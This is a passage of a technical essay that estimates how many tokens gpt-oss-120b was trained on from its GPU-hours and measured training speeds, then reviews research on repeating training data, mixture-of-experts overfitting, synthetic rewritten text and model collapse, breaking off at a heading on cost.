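OpenAI does not state the precision it used in pretraining. It was presumably 16 or 8 bits, because OpenAI converted most of the weights to 4 bits only in post-training, and an H100 has no faster mode for 4-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so pretraining at 8 bits would raise the estimate to 195 trillion tokens.

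Epoch AI's estimate of 150 trillion tokens is between the two results. The same table entry gives 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. To reach that total, the chips would have had to run at 66% of their 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high, or 33% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch AI therefore probably assumed 8-bit arithmetic or averaged the two possibilities.

### Varying the assumptions

The estimate could be too high for several reasons besides low utilisation. The 6ND rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In gpt-oss-120b this computation is small for short inputs, because attention in half of the layers covers only 128 tokens. Nvidia's *GPT OSS 120B*, a page of test results for the model, gives operation counts on newer chips that are about 6% higher than 6ND for inputs of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI extended the model's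 inputs to 131,072 tokens. Attention would take far more computation at that length, but developers usually train on such long inputs only briefly.

Some of the hours may also have gone into reinforcement learning. OpenAI lists the 2.1 million hours under the heading "Pretraining", which suggests that they cover only that stage, but it also says that "the training run" required them.

| Assumptions | 16-bit (trillion tokens) | 8-bit (trillion tokens) |
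|---|---:|---:|
| 40% utilisation | 98 | 195 |
| 30% utilisation | 73 | 147 |
| 20% utilisation | 49 | 98 |
| 40%, attention adds 6% | 92 | 184 |
| 40%, a fifth of the hours on reinforcement learning | 78 | 156 |
| 40%, half of the hours on reinforcement learning | 49 | 98 |
| 30%, attention adds 6%, a fifth on reinforcement learning | 55 | 110 |
| 20%, attention adds 6%, a fifth on reinforcement learning | 37 | 74 |

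Every 16-bit result is below 100 trillion tokens. Exceeding 100 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic would require 41% utilisation, even if OpenAI spent every hour on pretraining and attention required no extra computation. The 8-bit results fall below 100 trillion only at 20% utilisation or if reinforcement learning took half of the time.

The 30% row also covers training runs that save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Developers often do this, and it raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to as many as eight. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed but a quarter of that work was recomputation, the useful work used only 30% of peak.

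### Testing the method on known models

DeepSeek and Meta have published both GPU-hours and token counts for some of their models, so the same formula's estimates can be checked against the actual token counts. The estimates below assume 40% utilisation at 16-bit speed. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that does 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed but has slower links between chips.

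| Model | Active parameters (billion) | GPU-hours (million) | Published tokens (trillion) | Estimated tokens (trillion) | Estimate ÷ published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 2.66 | 14.8 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 2.38 | 22 | 33 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 | 5.0 | 40 | 70 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 1.3 | 15 | 39 | 2.6 |

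The formula overestimates the token count every time, and the error is larger for models with few active parameters. If gpt-oss-120b matched the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3, its estimate would fall from 98 trillion tokens to 85 trillion. The estimate would be 65 or 56 trillion with the efficiency of the two Llama 4 models, and 38 trillion with that of Llama 3 8B.

None of these models is a close match. The formula leaves out the time Meta's chips spent encoding Llama 4's images and video. Llama 3 8B is a dense model, and Meta may have had little reason to tune a run that used such a small part of its budget.

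The 8-bit figure may be too high, judging by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek did most of that model's arithmetic in 8 bits but achieved only 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak. Assuming 40% would have given an estimate of 34 trillion tokens, more than twice the true number.

### Measured training speeds

Nvidia has published speeds for training gpt-oss-120b itself, so there is no need to guess utilisation. Processing 100 trillion tokens in 2.1 million H100-hours would require each H100 to handle about 13,200 tokens a second.

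The fastest H100 result in Nvidia's *NeMo AutoModel Performance Summary* is 7,626 tokens a second on 64 chips at 16-bit precision. At that speed, which is 23% of the peak, the whole run would process 58 trillion tokens. Nvidia's *Performance* reports 5,984 tokens a second for a different Nvidia software package, which would give 45 trillion.

Both tests used artificial data and forced the router to send an equal share of tokens to every expert. In real training some experts get more tokens than others, and the chips holding the less-used experts have to wait. In August 2026, Nvidia ran the model on real text with normal routing and recorded only 1,966 tokens a second, which would come to 15 trillion over the full run. This test lasted 100 steps and was meant to check that the training set-up worked, so it is a poor guide to how fast a well-tuned run can be.

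OpenAI may well have trained faster than Nvidia did in its tests, because it wrote its own low-level software for the expert layers. DeepSeek's experience shows how much speed such work can add. DeepSeek-V3's published totals imply about 1,540 tokens a second per chip, while Nvidia's tests of the same model on H100s reached at most 1,002 in 16-bit and 1,297 in a single 8-bit test. If OpenAI beat Nvidia's best gpt-oss-120b result by the same margins, it processed between 69 and 89 trillion tokens.

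It is less clear how much 8-bit training would have helped. In Nvidia's 8-bit tests on H100s, the dense Llama 3.1-405B reached 40% of the peak, while two mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen3 family reached only 11% and 12%. The smaller of the two was faster in a 16-bit test with the other software package. Much of the time in training a mixture-of-experts model goes to moving tokens between chips, which faster arithmetic does not speed up.

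On newer GB300 chips, however, gpt-oss-120b processed about 33,000 tokens a second in 8 bits, compared with 19,400 in an earlier 16-bit test. If H100s sped up by the same proportion, Nvidia's best result would rise from the equivalent of 58 trillion tokens to 98 trillion. The model could therefore have been trained on 100 trillion tokens, but probably only with efficient 8-bit training.

Epoch AI's figure of 150 trillion tokens looks too high, because each H100 would have to process about 19,800 tokens a second, slightly more than Nvidia achieved on a GB300 at 16-bit precision. Most estimates based on measured speeds and comparable models fall between 45 and 90 trillion. A total in the middle of that range would be well above the 48 trillion of MiMo-V2.5, the largest that a developer has disclosed, and would be all text.

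### Why train a small model for so long?

If gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, were trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would have had about 19,600 tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is itself heavily overtrained, had about 2,500. Even with 60 trillion tokens, gpt-oss-120b would have had nearly five times as many per active parameter as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

No other large developer has disclosed a ratio this high for a comparable model, which is a reason to doubt the estimate. If OpenAI's chips ran at about 15% of their 16-bit peak, the dataset would be about 36 trillion tokens, the same size as Qwen3's. That efficiency is close to Llama 3 8B's and not far below that of Nvidia's slower software, so a dataset of ordinary size remains possible.

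The low cost also makes a very long run plausible. Doubling the length of this run would have cost only a few million dollars more, while the model's total size was limited because OpenAI wanted it to fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Unique, repeated or synthetic text

The calculation gives the total number of training tokens but not how many were unique. With only the 12 trillion unique tokens in the best open collections, OpenAI would have needed five passes to reach 60 trillion and more than eight to reach 100 trillion. The company runs its own web crawler and licenses text from publishers, so it may have needed fewer passes.

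The smaller model released at the same time, gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters. OpenAI reports that it took "almost 10x fewer" hours to train, or somewhat over 210,000. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, the formula gives about 14 trillion tokens, a seventh of the estimate for the larger model. Both estimates may be too high, but errors in utilisation partly cancel in the ratio. With Nvidia's measured speeds for both models, the formula still gives nearly six times as many tokens for the larger one.

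The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families show no such gap. OpenAI may have trained both gpt-oss models on the same collection, with several more passes for the larger one. It could equally have stopped training the smaller model early, or the larger model's hours could include more reinforcement learning.

Some of the text was probably synthetic. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* reports that the abstract of OpenAI's model card mentions "large-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. OpenAI does not say whether it did this during pretraining, where the outputs could account for trillions of tokens, or only afterwards.

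Early users found gpt-oss-120b good at reasoning but short of general facts. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review of the release, describes both gpt-oss models as having "very little inherent world knowledge". This weakness is not strong evidence about the training data, because a model of this size can store only a limited number of facts however much text it is trained on. It would still fit a training set made up largely of synthetic problems and solutions, and OpenAI says the data focused on science, mathematics and code, as well as general knowledge.

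## Training on the same text several times

A developer with 25 trillion unique tokens can reach 100 trillion training tokens by using each one four times. This takes as much compute as training on 100 trillion unique tokens, but a model learns less from text it has already processed, and too many passes make the model worse.

### The four-epoch finding

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeating data harms performance. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs processed 900 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model's size and the number of training tokens and varied only how many of those tokens were unique.

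One of the largest comparisons in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" was between two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one trained on 178 billion tokens in a single pass and the other on 44 billion tokens four times over (four epochs). The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. For up to four epochs, the differences in loss were too small to affect the models' scores on other tasks. With more epochs the gap widened, and in a run of 44 epochs the loss started to rise partway through training.

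Muennighoff and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. At 15, each repeat contributes about 6% less than the one before.

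With four passes over 25 trillion unique tokens, R is 3. The first pass counts in full, and the three repeats are worth about 24.2, 22.6 and 21.2 trillion fresh tokens. The total is 93 trillion, 7% less than 100 trillion fresh tokens. Ten passes over 10 trillion tokens also make 100 trillion training tokens, but they are worth only 78 trillion fresh tokens, and the last pass adds less than 6 trillion. By the same formula, DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens three times and got the benefit of about 95 trillion fresh tokens.

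However many passes a developer makes, D′ can never exceed 16 times U. (Epoch AI allowed at most a factor of five when it estimated the stock of text.)

R* varies between experiments. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated it at about 31 for ordinary language models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found 7.75 with common settings and 14 with strong weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text.

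| Experiments | R* | 25 trillion tokens, 4 passes | 10 trillion tokens, 10 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb text, usual weight decay (2026) | 7.75 | 87 | 63 |
| FineWeb text, strong weight decay (2026) | 14 | 92 | 76 |
| C4 text, original estimate (2023) | 15 | 93 | 78 |
| C4 text, smaller datasets (2025) | 31.2 | 97 | 88 |

The last two columns give the equivalent number of fresh tokens, in trillions. Relying on different experiments hardly changes the estimate for four passes, but it changes the estimate for ten passes by 25 trillion tokens.

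### Overfitting

In this formula, an extra pass over the text may not help, but it never does harm. But real models overfit. They memorise particular passages, so their loss keeps falling on the training text while it rises on new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2023 analysis left out most of the runs in which this happened.

Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty for repetition to the standard scaling law:

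L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·R·N/U

D counts all training tokens, so each repeat shrinks the third term as much as new text would. But each repeat also increases the last term, a penalty that depends on P, a constant estimated from experiments. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. In the paper's experiments, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among models trained for several epochs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. On the 2023 runs, it explained 94%, compared with 84%.

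The two formulas lead to different training plans. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best plan under the older formula was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under a more detailed version of the new formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one's loss was about 0.09 nats lower.

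### Do bigger models overfit sooner?

Larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs if the amount of text stays the same. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after about four.

In a second experiment, every model had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so larger models had more text. The best number of epochs on web pages stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as models grew from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. On code it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5. The best number of epochs therefore depended mainly on the amount of unique text per parameter. This is encouraging for very large training runs, because a model with 1 trillion parameters and 25 trillion unique tokens would have 25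 per parameter. The 8.7-billion-parameter model in the 2023 experiment had only about five, and it did almost as well with four passes over its text as it would have with new text.

Chai and Xiong also measured how many epochs it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. The number grows slowly with the ratio of training tokens to parameters (D/N), as 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24, and is about eight at 100 tokens per parameter. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, four passes over 25 trillion tokens would be well below that number, while ten passes over 10 trillion would exceed it.

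### Extrapolating to 25 trillion tokens

All of these experiments were tiny compared with a run of 100 trillion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues estimated their constants from runs that repeated FineWeb text, using at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 25 trillion unique tokens would be 2,000 times larger and train on about 30,000 times as much unique text.

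Their constants show how uncertain the extrapolation is. The table applies them to a model with 1 trillion parameters that makes four passes over 25 trillion tokens. The "gain" is how much the three repeats would lower the loss if they were fresh text, and the penalty has to be subtracted from it. The simple penalty uses the formula above. The detailed penalty adds three constants, so that the number of repeats, the model's size and the amount of text can each have a different effect.

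| Experiments behind the constants | Penalty | Gain (nats) | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FineWeb, usual weight decay | Simple | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| FineWeb, usual weight decay | Detailed | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | Simple | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | Detailed | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| C4, the 2023 runs | Simple | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| C4, the 2023 runs | Detailed | 0.015 | 0.07 |

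The penalties vary by a factor of 2,000. In two of the six rows, stopping after the first pass would be much better. In the other four, the repeats help, but in two of those the penalty cancels about 70% of the gain.

The two largest penalties are hard to believe. They come from constants that make repetition more harmful as a model and its dataset grow together, and Chai and Xiong saw little sign of this on web text over a 50-fold range of model sizes. By their formula, the same four passes raise the loss by about 0.006 nats compared with fresh text, and ten passes over 10 trillion tokens raise it by about 0.05. But their models were also small, and nobody has published a controlled test near this scale.

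Repeating text is safer for small models. Suppose OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters in total, for eight passes over the 12 trillion unique tokens in the best open collections. By Chai and Xiong's formula, the repetition would have raised its loss by only about 0.003 nats. Repeated text could therefore plausibly explain why the model took so much compute to train.

### Mixture-of-experts models

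Most of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which seem to tolerate less repetition than dense models. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two types at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, with up to 8.5 billion total parameters. They trained most models on about 20 tokens per active parameter and varied how many of those tokens were unique. Repetition began to harm dense models at eight passes over the text and mixture-of-experts models at four. The mixture-of-experts models were better than the dense ones when trained on fresh text, but much worse after 32 passes.

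The harm from repetition depended on a model's total parameters. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million in total, although each of those had only 80 million active. A developer who estimates the risk to a mixture-of-experts model from its active parameters alone will therefore underestimate it.

Jha and colleagues also found that the router's choices become stable early. In the second half of training, over 90% of tokens kept the same top expert from one check to the next, so each expert kept seeing much the same text. This may encourage memorisation, but it can't fully explain the overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the router's choices less stable. With enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models still outperformed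 dense ones even after 64 passes.

Four passes would probably do less harm to a frontier model than to these small ones, because the frontier model would have more unique tokens per parameter. The 244-million-parameter model had about 1.6 unique tokens per total parameter when trained for four passes. With a dataset of 25 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have about 16, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would have about nine.

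Jha and colleagues, however, found that training four times longer did not increase the number of passes the models tolerated. Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that a fourfold increase should raise that number by only about 40%. An experiment that doubles the number of passes at each step could easily miss an increase of that size.

### Training methods that get more from the same text

The usual training settings date from a time when developers rarely repeated text. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models, performance kept improving with model size.

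The researchers improved the results further with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than their estimate for the best possible single model of any size. They estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match all the improvements combined. Because running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, they also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

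If this saving held at a larger scale, about 19 trillion unique tokens could give the same result as 100 trillion. But the estimate assumes unlimited compute, and a company that can barely afford one frontier training run cannot train eight models and combine them. Higher weight decay needs no extra compute, but it is worth using only with heavy repetition. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70% but worsened models trained for only one epoch.

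A more radical change is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating a passage gives the model a new prediction task.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They estimated R* for diffusion models at about 500. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code, overtook a matching ordinary model.

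Diffusion models need far more compute to get this benefit, and the compute required grows faster than the dataset. Prabhudesai and colleagues give a formula for the amount of compute at which diffusion becomes the better choice. For 25 trillion unique tokens, it gives 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 50,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The formula is based on datasets a few hundred thousand times smaller, so the exact figure is unreliable, but diffusion is unlikely to become the best way to use a dataset of that size soon.

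Developers may not need diffusion to get its advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with dropout and weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens from ordinary models without success, but they kept weight decay at its usual low value. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), randomly hiding tokens helped ordinary models even when they were already trained with strong weight decay, though it took more compute.

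### Repeating good text or adding worse text

A developer short of good text can repeat it or loosen the filters. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that ten passes over strictly filtered text beat one pass over a looser selection, but only with stronger weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, ten passes instead of one lowered the average test score from 0.550 to 0.489. Doubling weight decay raised it to 0.523.

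Jha and colleagues found that a single pass over raw pages gave a better model than 32 passes over strictly filtered ones. They expect something between these extremes to work best. For a run of 100 trillion tokens, a developer might loosen the filters to get 25 trillion unique tokens instead of 12 trillion, and so make four passes instead of eight.

With enough compute, filtering might stop being useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes. Large models could even learn something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

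Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would become the better choice for the whole 240-trillion-token DCLM collection at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is not yet feasible, as it is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs they cite. Their samples contained far fewer duplicates than the full collection would, and they tested only dense models.

Developers can repeat some sources more than others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text but less than one through its Common Crawl text. Chai and Xiong's results suggest limits to this approach. Repeating code did more harm than repeating books, and concentrating the repeats on fewer passages raised the loss slightly. The spacing of the repeats mattered much more. Processing each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of returning to it in a later epoch, could do serious damage.

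Uneven repetition also makes small trial runs misleading, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of excellent text and makes it 1% of the training mixture. A trial run of 1 trillion tokens uses a tenth of that text, once. A full run of 100 trillion tokens with the same mixture uses all of it ten times, so a share that looked ideal in the trial may be too high.

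## Text written by models as training data

The Tencent forecast relies on synthetic text to fill any gap left by human writing. That expectation is based on *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to generate varied text with a model, but its training experiment used only about a million maths problems.

### A billion invented personas

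A model given the same prompt many times tends to write much the same thing. Ge and colleagues varied the prompt by adding a persona, a sentence or two describing an invented person. When asked for a maths problem, the model wrote about distances and fuel for a removal-van driver and about reaction rates for a chemist.

To collect personas, the researchers gave a model web pages from RedPajama-V2 and asked it who was likely to read or write each one. They then asked it for people close to each persona, such as a nurse's patients and colleagues, and repeated this step six times. After they removed near-duplicates, just over 1 billion personas remained.

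For the training test, GPT-4 wrote a maths problem for each of 1.09 million personas, and GPT-4o wrote the solutions. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on 1.07 million of the pairs. It solved 64.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 49.6% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. If each pair averaged 500 tokens, the training set had about half a billion tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 50 trillion. The text also came from models much stronger than the one trained on it. The result is therefore weak evidence that trillions of such tokens would help a developer pretrain a leading model.

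Generating 50 trillion tokens from a billion personas would require 50,000 tokens from each. The personas do add variety, because two very similar personas usually led to maths problems that were less similar than the personas were. But Ge and colleagues accept that whatever a model writes is essentially a form of the text it was trained on.

### Writing, rewriting and checking

In the persona method, a model writes from a prompt and takes the facts from its own parameters, so developers need a large, expensive model to get accurate text. In rewriting, a model rewords an existing document or changes its format, for example into questions and answers. The document provides the facts, so a small model can do the work. In mathematics and programming, developers can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the attempts that reach the right answer or pass tests.

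Rewriting has become the more common method for pretraining. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from prompts. Each model in the comparison had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them human text. The average score on 14 tests was 47.1% with Cosmopedia added, and 46.7% with plain summaries of web pages written by a smaller model. Much of the benefit of Cosmopedia may therefore come from packing information into fewer words, which summarising does with less computation.

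### Trinity Large's 8 trillion synthetic tokens

One of the largest documented uses of synthetic text is in Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee AI with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. DatologyAI, where the *BeyondWeb* researchers work, prepared the data. According to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, it generated over 8 trillion tokens:

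| Type | Tokens (trillion) | Method |
|---|---:|---|
| Web text | 6.5 | Turning good pages into questions and answers, making them more instructive, or reorganising them |
| Text in other languages | 1.0 | Similar rewriting |
| Code | 0.8 | Rewriting and improving selected code files |

These figures count the text generated, and Sirovatka and colleagues do not say how much of it the model processed. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens, sampled in proportion from a mixture of 20 trillion. If the mixture contained all 8.3 trillion synthetic tokens once, about 42% of it was synthetic, and the model processed about 7 trillion synthetic tokens.

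DatologyAI's 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text are about one and a half times the unique English text in Nemotron-CC, one of its sources. The company rewrote only documents it judged to be good, so it probably rewrote many of them several times.

Trinity shows that a fairly small company can obtain trillions of synthetic tokens and train a working model on them. But one training run is not enough to tell how much those tokens helped, and 50 trillion tokens would be six times as many as DatologyAI generated.

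### Rewriting compared with repetition

A developer who rewrites a document gets a new version to train on instead of a second pass over the same words. Moonshot AI tested whether this is better, using an early version of Kimi K2 and a collection of encyclopaedia text. It measured the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Kimi K2* gives these scores:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
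|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

The first rewrite accounted for 70% of the total gain, and nine more versions added only 1.6 percentage points. Moonshot used a model to rewrite long documents in short pieces, with the surrounding text as context, and then compared the results with the originals to catch changes in meaning. It also used the method on other large collections, rewriting each at most twice. The company still lists factual errors and applying the method to very large datasets among the unsolved problems.

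Maini and colleagues ran a broader comparison. In each case, half of the 20 billion training tokens were good web text, and only the other half changed:

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---:|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text | 46.2% |
| Continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| Rewrites of the same web text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

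Adding rewrites of documents already in the training set produced scores 3 percentage points higher than adding new human text. New facts are unlikely to explain the difference, since the rewrites drew on those same documents. Style could explain some of it, because many rewrites resemble the test questions. But increasing the share of naturally occurring conversation and question-and-answer text from under 4% to 50% raised scores by only 0.9 points.

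The table is less informative about a shortage of text. A second pass over the same text does little harm, as the small gap between the first two rows confirms, so these models had not run short of text. DatologyAI also sells its method, so it has an interest in the result.

Results from Hugging Face suggest that the form of the rewrite matters a great deal. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. A model trained only on good FineWeb pages averaged 11.8 out of 100. Replacing half of the training text with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the score to 13.1, and replacing half with maths word problems based on the pages raised it to 15.3. A model trained on human text from DCLM scored 13.8, so Wikipedia-style rewriting helped less than choosing a better human dataset.

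The most favourable result comes from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), in which models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters were given only a tenth of their compute-optimal data. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train a small rewriting model, rewarding it for clear writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that the main model had not yet learned well. When the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated new text.

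Depending on model size, this method matched the effect of 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repetition did. The two larger models did better than models trained on the same amount of unique human text. The gain may be smaller for a frontier model, because the models in the experiment had only about two unique tokens per parameter. A frontier model would probably have several times as many, so repetition would work better and rewriting would have less of an advantage over it.

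### How much synthetic text to mix in

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with one-fifth to one-tenth of the training. In tests of a finer range of mixtures, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from prompts did much worse when used alone, and its best share in a mixture was usually smaller.

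The human text in these experiments was unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting cleans up a messy page, so a developer who already filters carefully would probably see a smaller speed-up.

How the best share of synthetic text changes with model size is also unclear. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share less well, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the larger of two models benefited from more synthetic text. In its runs at the scale of 1 trillion tokens, the best amount was about 125 billion synthetic tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model and 250 billion for a 6-billion-parameter model. The study did not try more than 250 billion for the larger model, so that model's optimum could be higher.

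These shares determine how much human text a run of 100 trillion tokens would still require and how many times a developer would have to rewrite each document. Rewrites tend to be shorter than the originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), they averaged 708 tokens, while the source documents averaged 1,243. At that ratio, rewriting all 12.2 trillion tokens in the best open collections once would produce about 7 trillion tokens.

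| Synthetic share | Synthetic tokens (trillion) | Rewrites of each document | Human tokens (trillion) | Passes over the human text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 1.8 | 87.5 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 4.3 | 70 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 50 | 7.2 | 50 | 4.1 |

If models wrote 50% of the training text, the developer could stay close to four passes over the human text, which did little harm in small experiments. But it would have to rewrite every document about seven times, including the poor ones. Moonshot stopped at two rewrites. A 30% share would require fewer rewrites but more passes over the human text. Nobody has published a test of either combination near this scale. Large developers with more unique text could use fewer passes and rewrites.

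### Model collapse

Training on model-written text can also make later models worse. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. They trained a model on human text, then trained several more generations of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and errors built up.

A simple calculation shows why rare content is at risk. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new ones. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

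(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If a rare fact is missing from the documents one model writes, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained only on its output. This rarely happens to common facts, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

In this set-up, the developer throws the human text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can keep it and add each generation's output to the collection. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they compared the two approaches mathematically. If new output replaces the old data, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error is multiplied by

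1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. In the paper's experiments with small language models, the loss rose from one generation to the next when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated.

The reply assumes the collection keeps growing. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens would have to give human text a smaller share each time. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that even 1% synthetic text can cause collapse. Kang and colleagues discuss that work but saw no such damage from rewritten text mixed with web pages, although they did see some of the predicted harm from textbook-style text. Their experiments covered only one generation, so they could not have detected a slow decline over several.

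A developer who knows which text is synthetic and keeps the original text can therefore avoid model collapse. The risk is harder to manage in new web crawls, where machine-written articles have no label.

### New tokens and new facts

A rewrite adds little information to its source, so rewriting a collection of text will not supply the date of an event that the collection never mentions. In an example from Yu and Xiong, the source includes the fact that the Delphi method, a way of gathering expert opinion, came from the American military in the 1950s and 1960s. The synthetic version presents this as a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer. A model that trains on both versions may recall the fact more reliably, which would explain Moonshot's results on SimpleQA.

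A model that generates training text can add facts from its own training, which helps when it has learned more than the model being trained. A small company can therefore improve its model a lot by using text from a larger company's model. The developer of the best model has no better model to use, and the facts its own earlier models can add were mostly in its earlier datasets. Generated text can also introduce mistakes. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft, which relied heavily on synthetic text for its Phi models, acknowledged that this could weaken factual grounding and lead to more invented claims.

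Mathematics and code are different because a program can check the result. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, and a checker picks out the correct solution. Before the check, the model gave correct solutions a total probability of only 1%. Training on the chosen one therefore gives it information it did not have, equal to

−ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats

Checking a solution adds little information compared with the solution's length, which might be thousands of tokens, but that information concerns what the model usually gets wrong. The improved model can then solve harder problems, and those solutions become the next round of training data. A rewritten news article can't be checked in the same way, because a program can compare it with the source but can't tell whether the source was right.

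The checks are only as good as the tests or reference answers behind them. In the persona experiment, Ge and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's solutions without using any checks to select them. Two experts found that 193 of 200 sampled problems were valid, but that figure covers only the problems, not their solutions.

### The cost of 50 trillion tokens

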